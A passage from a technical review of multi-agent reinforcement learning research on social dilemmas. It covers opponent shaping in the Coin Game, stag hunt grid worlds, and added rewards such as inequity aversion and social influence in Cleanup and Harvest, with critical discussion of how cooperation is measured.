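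Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, use a measure that avoids some of these problems. Their definition requires that a cooperating agent raise the group's total reward whatever the others do. They count a group as fully cooperative when it earns as much as agents trained to maximize that total. Their agents first train alone and then with a gradually increasing number of others, so that the results reflect the game's incentives rather than poor play. However, the benchmark depends on how well agents learn from the group's reward, and the researchers note that such agents can become "lazy" because they are rewarded for what others do.

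### The same rewards in different surroundings

The comparison of Gathering and Wolfpack changed both the world and the payoffs. Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, kept the rewards fixed and changed only how the world behaves. Two agents move on a five-by-five grid with a stag and two plants. Each gets 25 if they reach the stag together and 2 for reaching a plant, while an agent that reaches the stag alone loses 1. The episode ends once both have received a reward or a penalty. The eight versions of the game differ in whether the agents start in fixed or random places, whether the stag starts in a fixed or random place, and whether the stag moves toward the nearest agent or at random.

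Independent learners hunted together much of the time in all four versions where the stag approached them. In three of the four versions where it moved at random, they settled on gathering plants almost exclusively and earned at most about 4 between them, when they could have earned 50. Neither a search for better training settings nor 48 million more training steps changed this.

The agents could hunt in these three versions. Yasir and colleagues trained new pairs with no reward for plants and a small penalty for each step, then restored the original rewards. These pairs continued to hunt and earned far more. The researchers used them as the cooperative policies, and the plant-eaters as the defecting ones, to estimate payoff matrices. The first player's payoffs follow.

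| What was random | R | T | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag's movement only | 15.29 | 2.02 | 1.98 | 0.49 |
| Stag's movement and agents' starting places | 10.76 | 1.95 | 1.93 | 0.45 |
| Everything | 8.38 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.42 |

All three are stag hunts. Yasir and colleagues say that the agents converged to the "risk-dominant" equilibrium, the safer one for a player unsure what the other will do. Their payoffs don't support this under the usual definition, in which the risk-dominant action is the best reply to a partner equally likely to hunt or eat plants. Against such a partner, hunting earns (8.38 + 0.42)/2 = 4.40 even in the last row, and eating plants earns 1.96. The incentives favor hunting, so the obstacle to it must lie in learning. Two untrained agents probably seldom reach a wandering stag at the same moment, and they lose a point for each failed attempt.

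The researchers attribute the failures to complexity, which they measure by the number of random features. That doesn't quite fit their results, because agents failed when only the stag's movement was random but succeeded when its starting place was random too. The stag's movement clearly matters, but the number of random features doesn't reliably predict failure.

Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, found a similar dependence in a hunt closer to Wolfpack, where the division of roles varied with the prey's relative speed and the rule for sharing the reward. Predators at least as fast as the prey caught it alone about 99 percent of the time, so partners added little. When predators were slower and shared the reward, some learned to block the prey's escape while others chased it. When only the captor was rewarded,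 slower predators usually all chased the prey. Larger groups still hunted more successfully when people controlled the prey, which is evidence that the predators' skill carried over to unfamiliar prey, but not that it would carry over to unfamiliar partners.

*A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) uses a different game, also called Wolfpack, in which a capture takes at least two hunters and a hunter that stands next to the prey alone loses 0.5. Because agents in this version have no incentive to hunt alone, joint hunting can't show that they resisted a temptation to do so.

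The designer can also remove the dilemma through the training objective. In Gallego's version of Gathering, a language model writes a program that all ten players run, and revises it to increase their average reward. Exploiting another player brings no benefit under this objective, since victim and attacker count equally. When the feedback also included measures of equality, sustainability and peace, the model wrote programs that divided the map into territories and never fired. With only the average reward as feedback, it wrote elaborate combat routines. The game and the reward were the same in both cases, and the total harvest hardly differed, at 4.59 and 4.58 apples per step for the stronger of two models.

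*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) varies the world far more widely. It draws maps and hidden rules from tens of millions of combinations and gives groups of language-model agents five attempts at each combination drawn. The agents worked out many of the rules and often earned more after the first attempt. But in a game where apples grow only if someone cleans a river, most groups left the cleaning to fewer and fewer agents, and in a harvesting game every group exhausted the orchard. Better knowledge of the environment did not reliably lead to more cooperation, much as larger networks did not in Gathering. However, the tests used only three combinations per game for each model, so they covered very little of the range.

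## Retaliation without memory in the Coin Game

To retaliate in a grid world, an agent has to recognize defection from its partner's movements and remember it. Researchers have tested this in a small grid world called the Coin Game, mostly with opponent shaping, in which an agent learns to influence how another agent learns. But in 2024 a network without memory did as well there as the best shaping method, so a high score in the Coin Game is poor evidence that an agent remembers what its partner did.

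### Anticipating the partner's next learning step

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method that accounts for the partner's next learning step, which independent learners ignore. To keep the notation short, suppose a single number describes each policy, x for the agent and y for its partner, and let V₁ and V₂ be their long-run rewards.

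1. LOLA assumes that the partner is an independent learner, which will change y by Δy = η · ∂V₂/∂y, where η is the size of its learning step.
2. Instead of maximizing V₁(x, y), the agent maximizes V₁(x, y + Δy), its reward after the partner has taken that step.
3. For a small step, this is approximately V₁(x, y) + Δy · ∂V₁/∂y.
4. The partner's step Δy depends on x, because the agent's policy affects what pays for the partner. The agent therefore changes x in the direction

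∂V₁/∂x + η · (∂V₁/∂y) · (∂²V₂/∂x∂y).

An independent learner would use only the first term. The second multiplies the agent's gain from an increase in y by the effect of x on the partner's incentive to increase y. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, y could be the partner's probability of cooperating and x the reliability with which the agent returns cooperation. The agent gains when its partner cooperates more, and reliable reciprocity makes cooperating more rewarding for the partner. The second term is therefore positive and pushes the agent toward reciprocity.

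In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 per round and mutual defection gives −2. Pairs of LOLA agents received −1.06 per round and, by the researchers' measure, played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81 percent. Independent learners received −1.98 per round but still scored 20.8 percent on the same measure, so a policy can score well above zero on it while almost always defecting.

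Foerster and colleagues claimed "emergent reciprocity and cooperation" in this game, and contrasted LOLA with earlier methods whose designers had written reciprocity into the algorithm. They supported the claim well by reporting how the agents responded to each outcome of the previous round. However, the agents in this test had access to their partners' exact policies.

LOLA also assumes that its opponent is an independent learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, paired LOLA with itself in a version of chicken where a crash gives each player −100. Each agent headed straight on to make the other swerve, and they averaged −85.96.

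### Shaping over many updates

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, treats the partner's whole course of learning as a larger game, in which each move is an entire episode of the original game. M-FOS chooses a policy for the episode, both agents play, and the partner updates its own policy. After a trial of many episodes, ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts how M-FOS chooses its policies so as to increase its total reward. M-FOS doesn't need a formula for how the partner learns.

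In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS earned −0.51 per round against an independent learner, which earned −2.14, less than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. M-FOS also exploited LOLA, earning −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, although Foerster and colleagues had found no gain from exploiting LOLA with a more elaborate version of itself. Two M-FOS agents learned to cooperate with each other, but their training began with independent learners as partners and gradually replaced them with M-FOS agents.

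Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) used a simpler arrangement in *The Good Shepherd*. Their agent keeps its policy fixed while its partner learns, and changes it only between trials. They tested the agent in 12 matrix games, where its policy could respond to the previous round, and in a resource-sharing game that included human players, but not in the Coin Game.

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) then introduced Shaper, a single recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. Shaper keeps this memory across episodes and clears it only at the end of a trial, so it can use both what has happened in the current episode and how its partner has changed over earlier ones. M-FOS needs two networks for this, and Good Shepherd has no memory beyond what its current observation reveals.

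### How the Coin Game works

Two players, each with a color, move around a small grid and collect coins in the two colors. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2. Players cooperate by collecting only coins of their own color.

As a simplified example, suppose 20 coins appear, ten of each color, and both players are equally fast.

- If both take only their own color, each gets 10.
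- If both take any coin they can reach, each collects ten coins, five of each color. Each gains 10 and loses 2 × 5 = 10 to the other, which leaves 0.
- If only one is indiscriminate, it takes all ten coins of its own color and half of the other's, for a total of 15. The other player collects five and loses 10, which leaves −5.

The payoffs are T = 15, R = 10, P = 0 and S = −5, which form a prisoner's dilemma.

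In Foerster and colleagues' experiment, independent learners collected coins regardless of color, while about 80 percent of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own color. The figure fell to about 60 percent when LOLA agents had to estimate their partners' policies from behavior. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds*, written for a wider audience, says LOLA produces agents that "succeed at the coin game".

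These results show cooperation but can't establish reciprocity, because an agent that always took only coins of its own color would score 100 percent. Foerster and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the game "requires high dimensional recurrent policies for agents to learn to reciprocate". Lu and colleagues also gave M-FOS a recurrent policy in this game so that it could respond to its partner.

### The memoryless network

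Khan and colleagues trained each method with independent learners as partners, then tested it with new learners. The table gives average rewards per episode, the tested agent's first and its partner's second. For M-FOS, it shows results from the better of its two training procedures.

| Tested agent | Coin Game | Prisoner's dilemma "in the Matrix" |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 4.63, −3.35 | 22.44, 21.49 |
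| Good Shepherd | 5.44, −4.17 | 16.16, 24.35 |
| M-FOS | 3.13, 2.27 | 15.49, 23.88 |
| Independent learner, already trained | 0.70, −0.30 | 6.33, 6.96 |
| Independent learner, trained with its partner | 0.47, 0.26 | 5.56, 5.56 |

Good Shepherd, which received only the current state of the grid, scored highest in the Coin Game. Its lead over Shaper was not much larger than the variation between runs and nearly disappeared in trials of 5,000 episodes, where the scores were 5.38 and 5.21. Still, Shaper showed no visible advantage from having memory.

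Khan and colleagues argue that players can retaliate without memory because the positions on the grid often reveal what has just happened. In their version of the game, as soon as a player collects a coin, a new one of the same color appears on a random square. Apart from a rare coincidence at the start of an episode, both players and a red coin share a square only when both players moved onto the same red coin and its replacement landed there too. The blue player must then have taken a red coin, so the red player can retaliate based on the current positions alone.

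This example covers only some defections, and Good Shepherd's score doesn't prove that it retaliated at all. An agent can also score well by collecting coins quickly. Late in training, a shaping agent knows the grid well, while each new partner starts from scratch. Khan and colleagues found that a skilled agent could take the coins before its partner reached them, leaving the partner too little reward to learn from. The partner then does badly, as it would against an agent that deliberately steers its learning, but the cause is only a difference in skill.

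A comparison with an already trained independent learner helps separate skill at collecting coins from shaping. That agent could collect coins but had not learned to shape others, and it earned only 0.70, so skill at collecting coins is unlikely to account for scores of 4.63 and 5.44. Shaper's behavior also varied with its partner's. It began by taking a coin of its own color about 15 percent of the time when neither player had collected anything, and about 25 percent of the time when its partner had already taken a coin of the partner's own color. This suggests that Shaper responded to its partner in some way that did not need a long memory.

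The result means that a good score in the Coin Game is not enough to establish that an agent remembers and reciprocates. It does not show that LOLA's agents retaliated without memory. Khan and colleagues did not include LOLA in this comparison, and Foerster and colleagues' version of the game had one randomly colored coin at a time, so the positions may have revealed less.

### Exploitation in one game, mutual gain in another

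Khan and colleagues also used games "in the Matrix", from the Melting Pot suite of multi-agent tests. Players walk around a grid collecting Cooperate and Defect coins, then fire a beam to interact. The coins a player holds determine its probability of cooperating in an ordinary matrix game. For example, a player with one Cooperate coin and three Defect coins has a 25 percent chance of cooperating.

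Shaper exploited its partner in the Coin Game, but in the prisoner's dilemma "in the Matrix" both players earned about four times as much as two independent learners. The contrast was sharper for Good Shepherd, whose partner lost heavily in the Coin Game but earned more than Good Shepherd in the prisoner's dilemma. All the shaping agents maximized only their own reward, so whether the partner benefited depended on the game.

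Shaper's method of getting its partner to cooperate also depended on how the designers had stocked the map. Early in a trial, Shaper picked up almost all the coins, especially the Defect coins. This left the partner with Cooperate coins, and it earned some reward by using them and learned to collect more. This strategy would work less well on a map with an unlimited supply of Defect coins.

This game does not require much memory either. Good Shepherd did slightly better than M-FOS, and the game shows both players' coins for five steps after each interaction. Memory made a clearer difference in matching pennies, where one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. In the "in the Matrix" version, Good Shepherd earned 0.00 per episode, Shaper 0.14 and M-FOS 0.11. A fixed policy without memory has little chance of gaining an advantage here, because a partner that learns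 can always protect itself by choosing at random.

### Matches between shaping agents

The researchers then paired the shaping agents with each other in the prisoner's dilemma "in the Matrix". None had trained with another shaping agent, and none updated its network during the matches. Each row gives one agent's rewards against the agents named at the top of the columns.

| | Shaper | Good Shepherd | M-FOS |
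|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 16.48 | 28.61 | 7.32 |
| Good Shepherd | 20.23 | 0 | 1.91 |
| M-FOS | 5.08 | 1.35 | 16.25 |

In three of the six possible pairings, at least one agent earned less than the 5.56 that two independent learners earn. Two copies of Good Shepherd earned nothing, perhaps because they never interacted, since players receive rewards only when they interact. M-FOS did well with a copy of itself but badly with both other methods.

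Khan and colleagues take these matches as evidence that Shaper learns more robust policies. It outscored both rivals, but when it played M-FOS, their combined score was little higher than that of two independent learners. Success at shaping a learner is weak evidence of how well two shaping agents will cooperate.

### Checks for a shaping result

Khan and colleagues propose checking that the partner can learn at all:

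- **Train a new learner against an already trained independent learner.** If the newcomer can't learn to play, a shaping agent may succeed just by depriving its partners of rewards.
- **Count the coins each player collects.** A competent partner should pick up about as many as one that trained beside a player standing still.
- **Change what the partner sees if it fails.** In the Coin Game, new learners became competent once the researchers gave them a view of the grid centered on themselves.

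The researchers also tested whether Shaper used its memory. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they stopped the partner's learning after two episodes, after which the best response is to exploit the partner's fixed policy. Shaper earned −0.8 per round, compared with −1.25 for a version whose memory was cleared between episodes. In matching pennies with only two rounds per episode, Shaper earned 0.5 and the version with cleared memory earned 0. With 100 rounds both earned 0.5, because a long episode gives an agent time to work out its partner's policy from scratch. Whether memory of earlier episodes appears to matter can therefore depend on episode length alone.

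Their main result also suggests including a memoryless agent as a check whenever the claim is about reciprocity. Moving both players to random squares after every pickup would test their explanation directly. If Good Shepherd's score then fell but Shaper's did not, Good Shepherd must have been using the players' positions in place of memory.

Longer retaliation already existed in *Coins*, a version of the game described in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022). After an agent takes a single coin of the wrong color, some programmed partners take coins of both colors for the next 100 steps. This tests whether the agent can avoid provoking lasting retaliation, but not whether it retaliates itself.

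### Later work on shaping

Much of the later research avoids the Coin Game's flaw by using repeated matrix games. Weis and colleagues, whose agents learned to cooperate when they had to work out whom they were playing, tested only the repeated prisoner's dilemma. To find the cause, they first trained an agent to adapt to fixed policies within an episode. They then froze its network and trained a second agent against it, which learned to exploit this adaptability. When they trained two such exploiters together, both moved toward cooperation. These experiments are good evidence about the mechanism, but a matrix game can't be used to test whether agents recognize defection from behavior.

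Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, did the same kind of experiment with a small language model in matrix games. The shaping agent's prompt included a count of every outcome so far in the trial, while its partner saw only the last round. The count gave the agent, as text, the memory that Shaper has to maintain for itself. As with Shaper, the outcome for the partner depended on the game. The agent exploited its partner in the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and chicken, but raised the joint reward in the stag hunt and in a modified, cooperative prisoner's dilemma.

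Other researchers have used richer environments. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, report cooperation in a sequential social dilemma adapted from Melting Pot. This partly answers the objection, although the current state of a richer environment can still reveal what happened earlier, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma "in the Matrix". *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies a method called Advantage Alignment to investment decisions. The method favors actions that help another agent if the learner's own recent results have been better than expected, and actions that hurt it if they have been worse. The learning rule therefore includes something close to reciprocity before training begins.

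*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) introduces the Reciprocator, an agent that gets an extra reward for reciprocating its partner's behavior, and tests it in the Coin Game. The paper acknowledges that the game does not require memory, but explains that its authors lacked the computing power to test games over longer periods.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the three-by-three Coin Game, along with four repeated matrix games. Its method, DUOS, learns a rule for updating an agent's policy from the agent's own experience. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner that learned independently ended up cooperating in 92.9 percent of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4 percent. When the researchers froze DUOS's policy after the first match, the partner cooperated in only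 14.1 percent. This is a strong test of shaping because it shows that the partner was responding to changes in DUOS's policy over time.

Two copies of DUOS cooperated almost completely by the end of their matches, but the training had encouraged this. Self-play made up 40 percent of the initial training mix, and during self-play the researchers credited each copy with the average of both agents' rewards, so exploiting the other copy brought no advantage.

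In the Coin Game, Lee and colleagues gave DUOS's policy a record of which color each player had last collected, so the agent didn't need to remember or infer it. The learned rule was almost identical to ordinary independent learning, yet DUOS came third of five methods in the tournament. It also scored best of the five when playing copies and separately trained versions of itself, although those matches averaged only 0.014 per step, barely above the zero that indiscriminate collecting earns. Shaper came first against the other methods and last against itself. The tournament did not include Good Shepherd, so it did not show whether a memoryless agent would again have done as well as Shaper.

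## Added rewards in Cleanup and Harvest

Opponent-shaping agents learn from the game's own rewards. In reward shaping, the designer instead encourages cooperation by adding rewards or penalties, such as a penalty for earning more than others. Cleanup and Harvest, two games for larger groups, became common tests of this approach. The additions raised the groups' earnings in both games, but what worked in one often did much less in the other, and researchers had to tune the size of each reward or penalty.

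### A river and an orchard

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) studied both games with groups of five agents. Each agent sees only its surroundings and gets 1 point for every apple it collects.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field some distance from a river that keeps filling with waste. The apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and above a certain level they stop growing. Each episode starts just above that level, so no agent can earn points until one of them cleans the river. Cleaning earns no points, and the agents waiting in the field are the first to reach the new apples.

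Harvest follows the orchard game of Perolat and colleagues, where apples regrow faster near other apples and never in a bare patch. An empty spot with at least three apples nearby has a 5 percent chance of growing a new one each step, for an average wait of about 20 steps. With one apple nearby, the chance is 0.5 percent and the average wait is 200 steps. An agent that leaves the last apples alone protects the stock but risks losing them to another agent.

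Agents in both games can fine each other with a beam. When the beam hits, the shooter loses 1 point and the target loses 50. A public contest later included a version of Cleanup.

### Schelling diagrams

A payoff table becomes unwieldy with five players. A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, instead uses two curves to show what a player earns by cooperating and by defecting, depending on how many of the others cooperate. Let C(n) and D(n) be the average payoffs of a cooperator and a defector when n players cooperate in total. If k of the others cooperate, the player chooses between cooperating for C(k + 1) and defecting for D(k).

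In a simplified example, each cooperator gives up 3 points to create 10, which all five players share equally. Each cooperator therefore adds 2 points to everyone's payoff.

| Others who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for cooperating | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Payoff for defecting | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The game is a social dilemma because every player prefers universal cooperation (7) to both universal defection (0) and being the only cooperator (−1), yet gets a higher payoff by defecting. Defection has the advantage at both the left end of the table (fear) and the right end (greed).

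For the Harvest diagram, Hughes and colleagues made some agents cooperate by preventing them from picking apples where few were left. For Cleanup, they made some agents defect by removing their ability to clean, and gave the rest a small group reward so that they would clean. The researchers write that the diagrams "prove that our environments are indeed social dilemmas". This holds for the policies they compared, but the diagrams leave out others, such as cleaning part of the time or fining agents that don't clean.

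### Guilt and envy

The added reward that Hughes and colleagues tested comes from a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike unequal outcomes. Agent i learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where rᵢ is its reward from the game, N is the number of agents and the sums run over all the others. Each e is a running total of an agent's recent rewards, in which older rewards gradually fade. Agents need this total because they rarely collect apples at the same moment, and the researchers let every agent see everyone's total.

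The α term penalizes an agent for being behind, as a simple model of envy, and the β term penalizes it for being ahead, as a model of guilt. After trying a range of values, the researchers got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. At these values, an agent whose total is 2 points below everyone else's loses 10 points on that step, and one whose total is 2 points above loses 0.1.

Ordinary independent learners did badly in both games. Guilt helped in Cleanup, but envy did not. In a group of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, while a single envious agent among five could make the group's harvesting sustainable by fining the others. These fines used up a large part of the group's gains.

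Hughes and colleagues explain the difference by what each game requires. Cleaning produces apples for others, so a guilty agent quickly learns that cleaning narrows the gap between its rewards and theirs. Harvest requires agents to hold back, and a fine can discourage overpicking as it happens. In both games, the added reward turns a delayed harm into an immediate penalty. When the researchers tested this explanation by delaying the guilt and envy penalties, the benefit disappeared.

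A designer therefore has to know which kind of dilemma the agents face before choosing between the two. The mix of agents also matters. Cooperation based on guilt required a whole group of guilty agents, because selfish agents exploited guilty ones.

### A reward for influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for changing what others do. An agent's reward is

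r = a·e + b·c,

where e is now the reward from the game, c measures influence, and a and b are weights. To calculate c, the researchers ask how another agent would have behaved had this one acted differently:

1. Take the probabilities of the other agent's possible actions, given what this agent actually did.
2. Work out the same probabilities for each action this agent could have taken, and average them according to how likely it was to take each.
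3. Measure the distance between the two results as Σ p · ln(p/q), where p is a probability from step 1 and q the matching one from step 2.
4. Add up these distances for all the other agents.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to move or stand still, and its partner heads for the apples with probability 0.9 if the agent moves and 0.1 if it stands still. The partner's average probability of heading for the apples is then 0.5, so either action gives the agent an influence reward c of 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the partner ignores the agent, c is 0.

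The researchers tested three versions. The basic version calculated influence from the other agents' actual policies, the second rewarded influence through messages, and the third had each agent learn to predict the others. The table gives the groups' total rewards, with the results of Hughes and colleagues for comparison.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 89 | 485 |
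| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with learned predictions | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat independent learners in both games, but none beat inequity aversion in both, and the version that did best in Cleanup did worst in Harvest.

The best value of b also differed between the games. It was 0.146 in Cleanup and 0.224 in Harvest for the basic version, 2.752 and 4.825 for messages, and 0.620 and 2.521 for learned predictions. In Cleanup, messages worked best when the reward for sending them excluded apples (a = 0). The researchers ran an equally large search for the baselines over the settings they shared with the influence agents, and influence kept its advantage when results were averaged over the five best settings. The gain therefore does not depend on a single setting, but it does come from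 weights fitted to each game.

Jaques and colleagues write that the reward "gave rise not only to cooperative behavior, but to emergent communication". In one Cleanup run, the influencing agent moved only when it was going for an apple, so others could infer from its movements that there were apples they couldn't see. Nobody had programmed this signal, but the agent received a reward whenever others reacted to it, which gave it a direct incentive to become informative.

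The influence reward's formula does not distinguish helping from harming. In a small test game, one agent could release another from a box, and did so in 88 percent of episodes with the influence reward and in none without it. The researchers built this game to check that the reward worked as expected, and the most influential action in it happened to help the other agent. Locking a free agent in a box would also change that agent's behavior. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can be uncooperative and that the result may depend on the environment and on the balance between the two rewards.

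Their Harvest results also show a problem with measuring cooperation by total reward. In some runs one agent never learned to pick apples, which left more for regrowth and raised the group's total. The researchers excluded these runs. They also weighted the totals by how equally the agents had shared them, and influence still did better.

### Payments and penalties between agents

Agents can also reward and punish each other directly. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, gave each agent one policy for acting in the game and another for deciding whether to reward, penalize or ignore each of the others. If gᵢⱼ is what agent i gives agent j, which is negative for a penalty, the two policies learn from different rewards:

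- acting: rᵢ + h · Σ gⱼᵢ
- giving: rᵢ − k · Σ |gᵢⱼ|

The effect factor h sets how strongly an incentive affects its recipient, and the cost factor k sets how much reward the giver loses. The researchers chose h = 1.0 so that incentives would not outweigh the game's own rewards. They chose k = 0.1 because a higher value could stop agents from giving incentives at all, while a lower value could make incentives proliferate. An agent loses 0.1 reward to give another agent 1, and the designer supplies the other 0.9.

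Even then, when the researchers let the giving policy learn from the incentives an agent received, agents rewarded each other constantly, regardless of what the others were doing. The second formula therefore leaves out received incentives.

Incentives also create a new dilemma, since each agent would rather let someone else provide them. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with a one-step game in which agents can contribute to a common pool, free-ride, stay out, or contribute and also punish free-riders. A punisher's payoff is lower than that of an agent that only contributes, by 0.35 times the share of free-riders. If a fifth of the group free-rides, the difference is only 0.07, but it steadily moves learners away from punishing, and free-riding then spreads. No starting mix of the four behaviors led to lasting cooperation.

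The method adds a training term that pushes agents that behave similarly in the game to reward and punish similarly. In Cleanup with five agents, three learned to collect apples and reward the two that cleaned. Without this term, the method did worse than every baseline, including ordinary selfish learners, in groups of five and ten. The ablation is strong evidence that the term matters, and that letting agents reward and punish each other without it can be worse than not letting them do so at all.

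The method doesn't need to identify cooperation and defection, which the researchers count as an advantage, but the designer still chooses the quantities it uses to group agents, such as how much they have recently harvested and cleaned. The comparison with two earlier methods, inequity aversion and social influence, is also uneven. Both ran with settings tuned on the earlier versions of the games, while in the new versions the maps were different, agents couldn't turn, and Cleanup episodes lasted only 50 or 100 steps.

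In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) require every gift to come out of the giver's own reward. They criticize an earlier method, LIO, for creating its payments from nothing, which partly changes the game. In their method, agent i's reward becomes Σ wⱼᵢ · rⱼ, where wⱼᵢ is the fraction of agent j's reward that j gives to i. Each agent's fractions, including the one it keeps, add up to 1.

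The group's total reward then stays the same, but the dilemma may disappear. Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, T = 4, P = 1 and S = 0 gives half its reward to the other. A lone defector and the cooperator it exploits now get 2 each. Cooperating earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 2 instead of 1 against a defector, so neither player has a reason to defect. This doesn't explain why a selfish agent would share. Kong and colleagues use a formula to set the size of each gift according to how much the other agent's action helped, so the agents don't have to learn to be generous.

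### Whether added rewards solve the dilemma

Khan and colleagues object that reward shaping "blurs the line between the problem setting" and the method. As with Altmann and colleagues' payoff swap, agents trained on altered payoffs may no longer face a dilemma. If they don't, their cooperation is weak evidence of how they would act in the original game. The half-sharing example supports this objection.

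The defence of added rewards is that people don't act only on their own material payoffs either. In the dictator game, a participant decides how much of a sum of money to give an anonymous stranger. A purely selfish player would give nothing, but most people give between 10 and 50 percent. Hughes and colleagues built a grid version in which one player can press a button to send its uneaten apples to the other. Selfish learners didn't press it, while those with an added penalty for guilt often did. The researchers want to know which individual preferences lead groups to cooperate, so they reject training everyone on the group's total reward, which would assume the altruism they hope to explain.

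The question is legitimate, and the improvements are real, since researchers score the groups by the game's own rewards and not by the added ones. But the answer would be more convincing if the preferences came from measurements of people. Hughes and colleagues chose the values of α and β that worked best. They also say that the success of inequity aversion depends on the task, and leave open whether learners could evolve such a preference by themselves. Their experiments support the claim that groups with a certain preference do better in a certain game, but Khan and colleagues are right that the experiments don't support the claim that self-interested learners will come to cooperate.

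### When rewards change after tuning

If the added rewards are part of the solution, they should keep working when the game changes slightly. Altmann and colleagues tested several older methods, using settings from earlier work, while changing the size of the game's own rewards during training. In one test these rewards rose steadily to five times their original size, and in another they shrank to about 2 percent. The remaining tests used sudden jumps and a fading oscillation. The games remained the same dilemmas except when rewards came close to zero.

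Agents that exchanged tokens of fixed value kept cooperating only in Harvest, and only when rewards rose steadily. Otherwise their cooperation fell, sometimes below that of learners with no added reward. With LIO, in which agents learn how much reward to give each other, cooperation withstood the changes in rewards only in a four-player version of the Coin Game. With the method that Altmann and colleagues propose, cooperation fell briefly when rewards approached zero and then recovered.

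Inequity aversion failed in the repeated prisoner's dilemma even before the rewards changed, because the values that worked in Cleanup and Harvest barely reduced the temptation to defect and made being exploited much worse. When one player defects, the defector's payoff becomes T − β(T − S) and the victim's becomes S − α(T − S). With T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3, those values lower the defector's payoff from 0 to −0.15, still well above the −1 for mutual cooperation, and the victim's from −3 to −18. Removing greed would take a β of at least (T − R)/(T − S), which is 1/3 here, nearly seven times the tuned value. No positive α can remove fear, because the α term only lowers the victim's payoff.

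This failure occurred because coefficients tuned for one game didn't suit another. It has little to do with the size of the rewards, since doubling every payoff would leave the required β at 1/3. The influence reward, which the researchers did not test, should be more sensitive to size. If the value of an apple rose from 1 point to 10, influence would count for a tenth as much relative to apples unless someone adjusted its weight.

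### How much sharing different games need

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared nine games, including seven-player versions of Cleanup and Harvest. In one set of experiments, each agent kept a fraction of its reward and divided the rest equally among the others. The researchers measure sharing by a ratio, the value to an agent of another agent's apple divided by the value of its own. At a ratio of 0.5 with seven players, an agent keeps 25 percent of its reward and gives 12.5 percent to each of the other six. The table gives average group returns in four of the games.

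| Game | No sharing | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Cooperative mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

Every game required some sharing, but the amount varied widely. A ratio of 0.25 gave nearly the best result in the mining game, where agents can dig for iron alone or for gold together, but almost no improvement in Harvest. In Cleanup, full sharing gave little more than half the best return, although results at the middle ratios varied a lot between runs. Guo and colleagues suggest that when everyone receives the same reward, agents can't easily tell which of their own actions earned it, and some can stop contributing. Jaques and colleagues had similarly found that, among agents trained on the group's reward in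 Cleanup, at least one ended up with nothing whenever the group scored more than 20 points.

The measure of cooperation was a problem here too. For Harvest, Guo and colleagues count the apples left on the map. Agents trained to care only about others sometimes left apples for each other until nobody picked any, and they still scored very well on this measure.

Harvest itself also differs between studies. The table shows the chance per step that an apple regrows, depending on how many other apples are nearby.

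| Version | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 0 | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| Dong and colleagues | 0 | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| SocialJax | 0 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

When a patch has only two apples left, so that each empty spot has at most two neighboring apples, it recovers far faster in the version by Dong and colleagues than in SocialJax. In SocialJax, an apple takes 1,000 steps on average to regrow in a spot next to a single apple, which is as long as a whole episode in the original game. The damage from overpicking therefore lasts much longer in SocialJax, so a method that sustains the orchard in one version may not sustain it in another.

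## Messages that change nothing in matrix games

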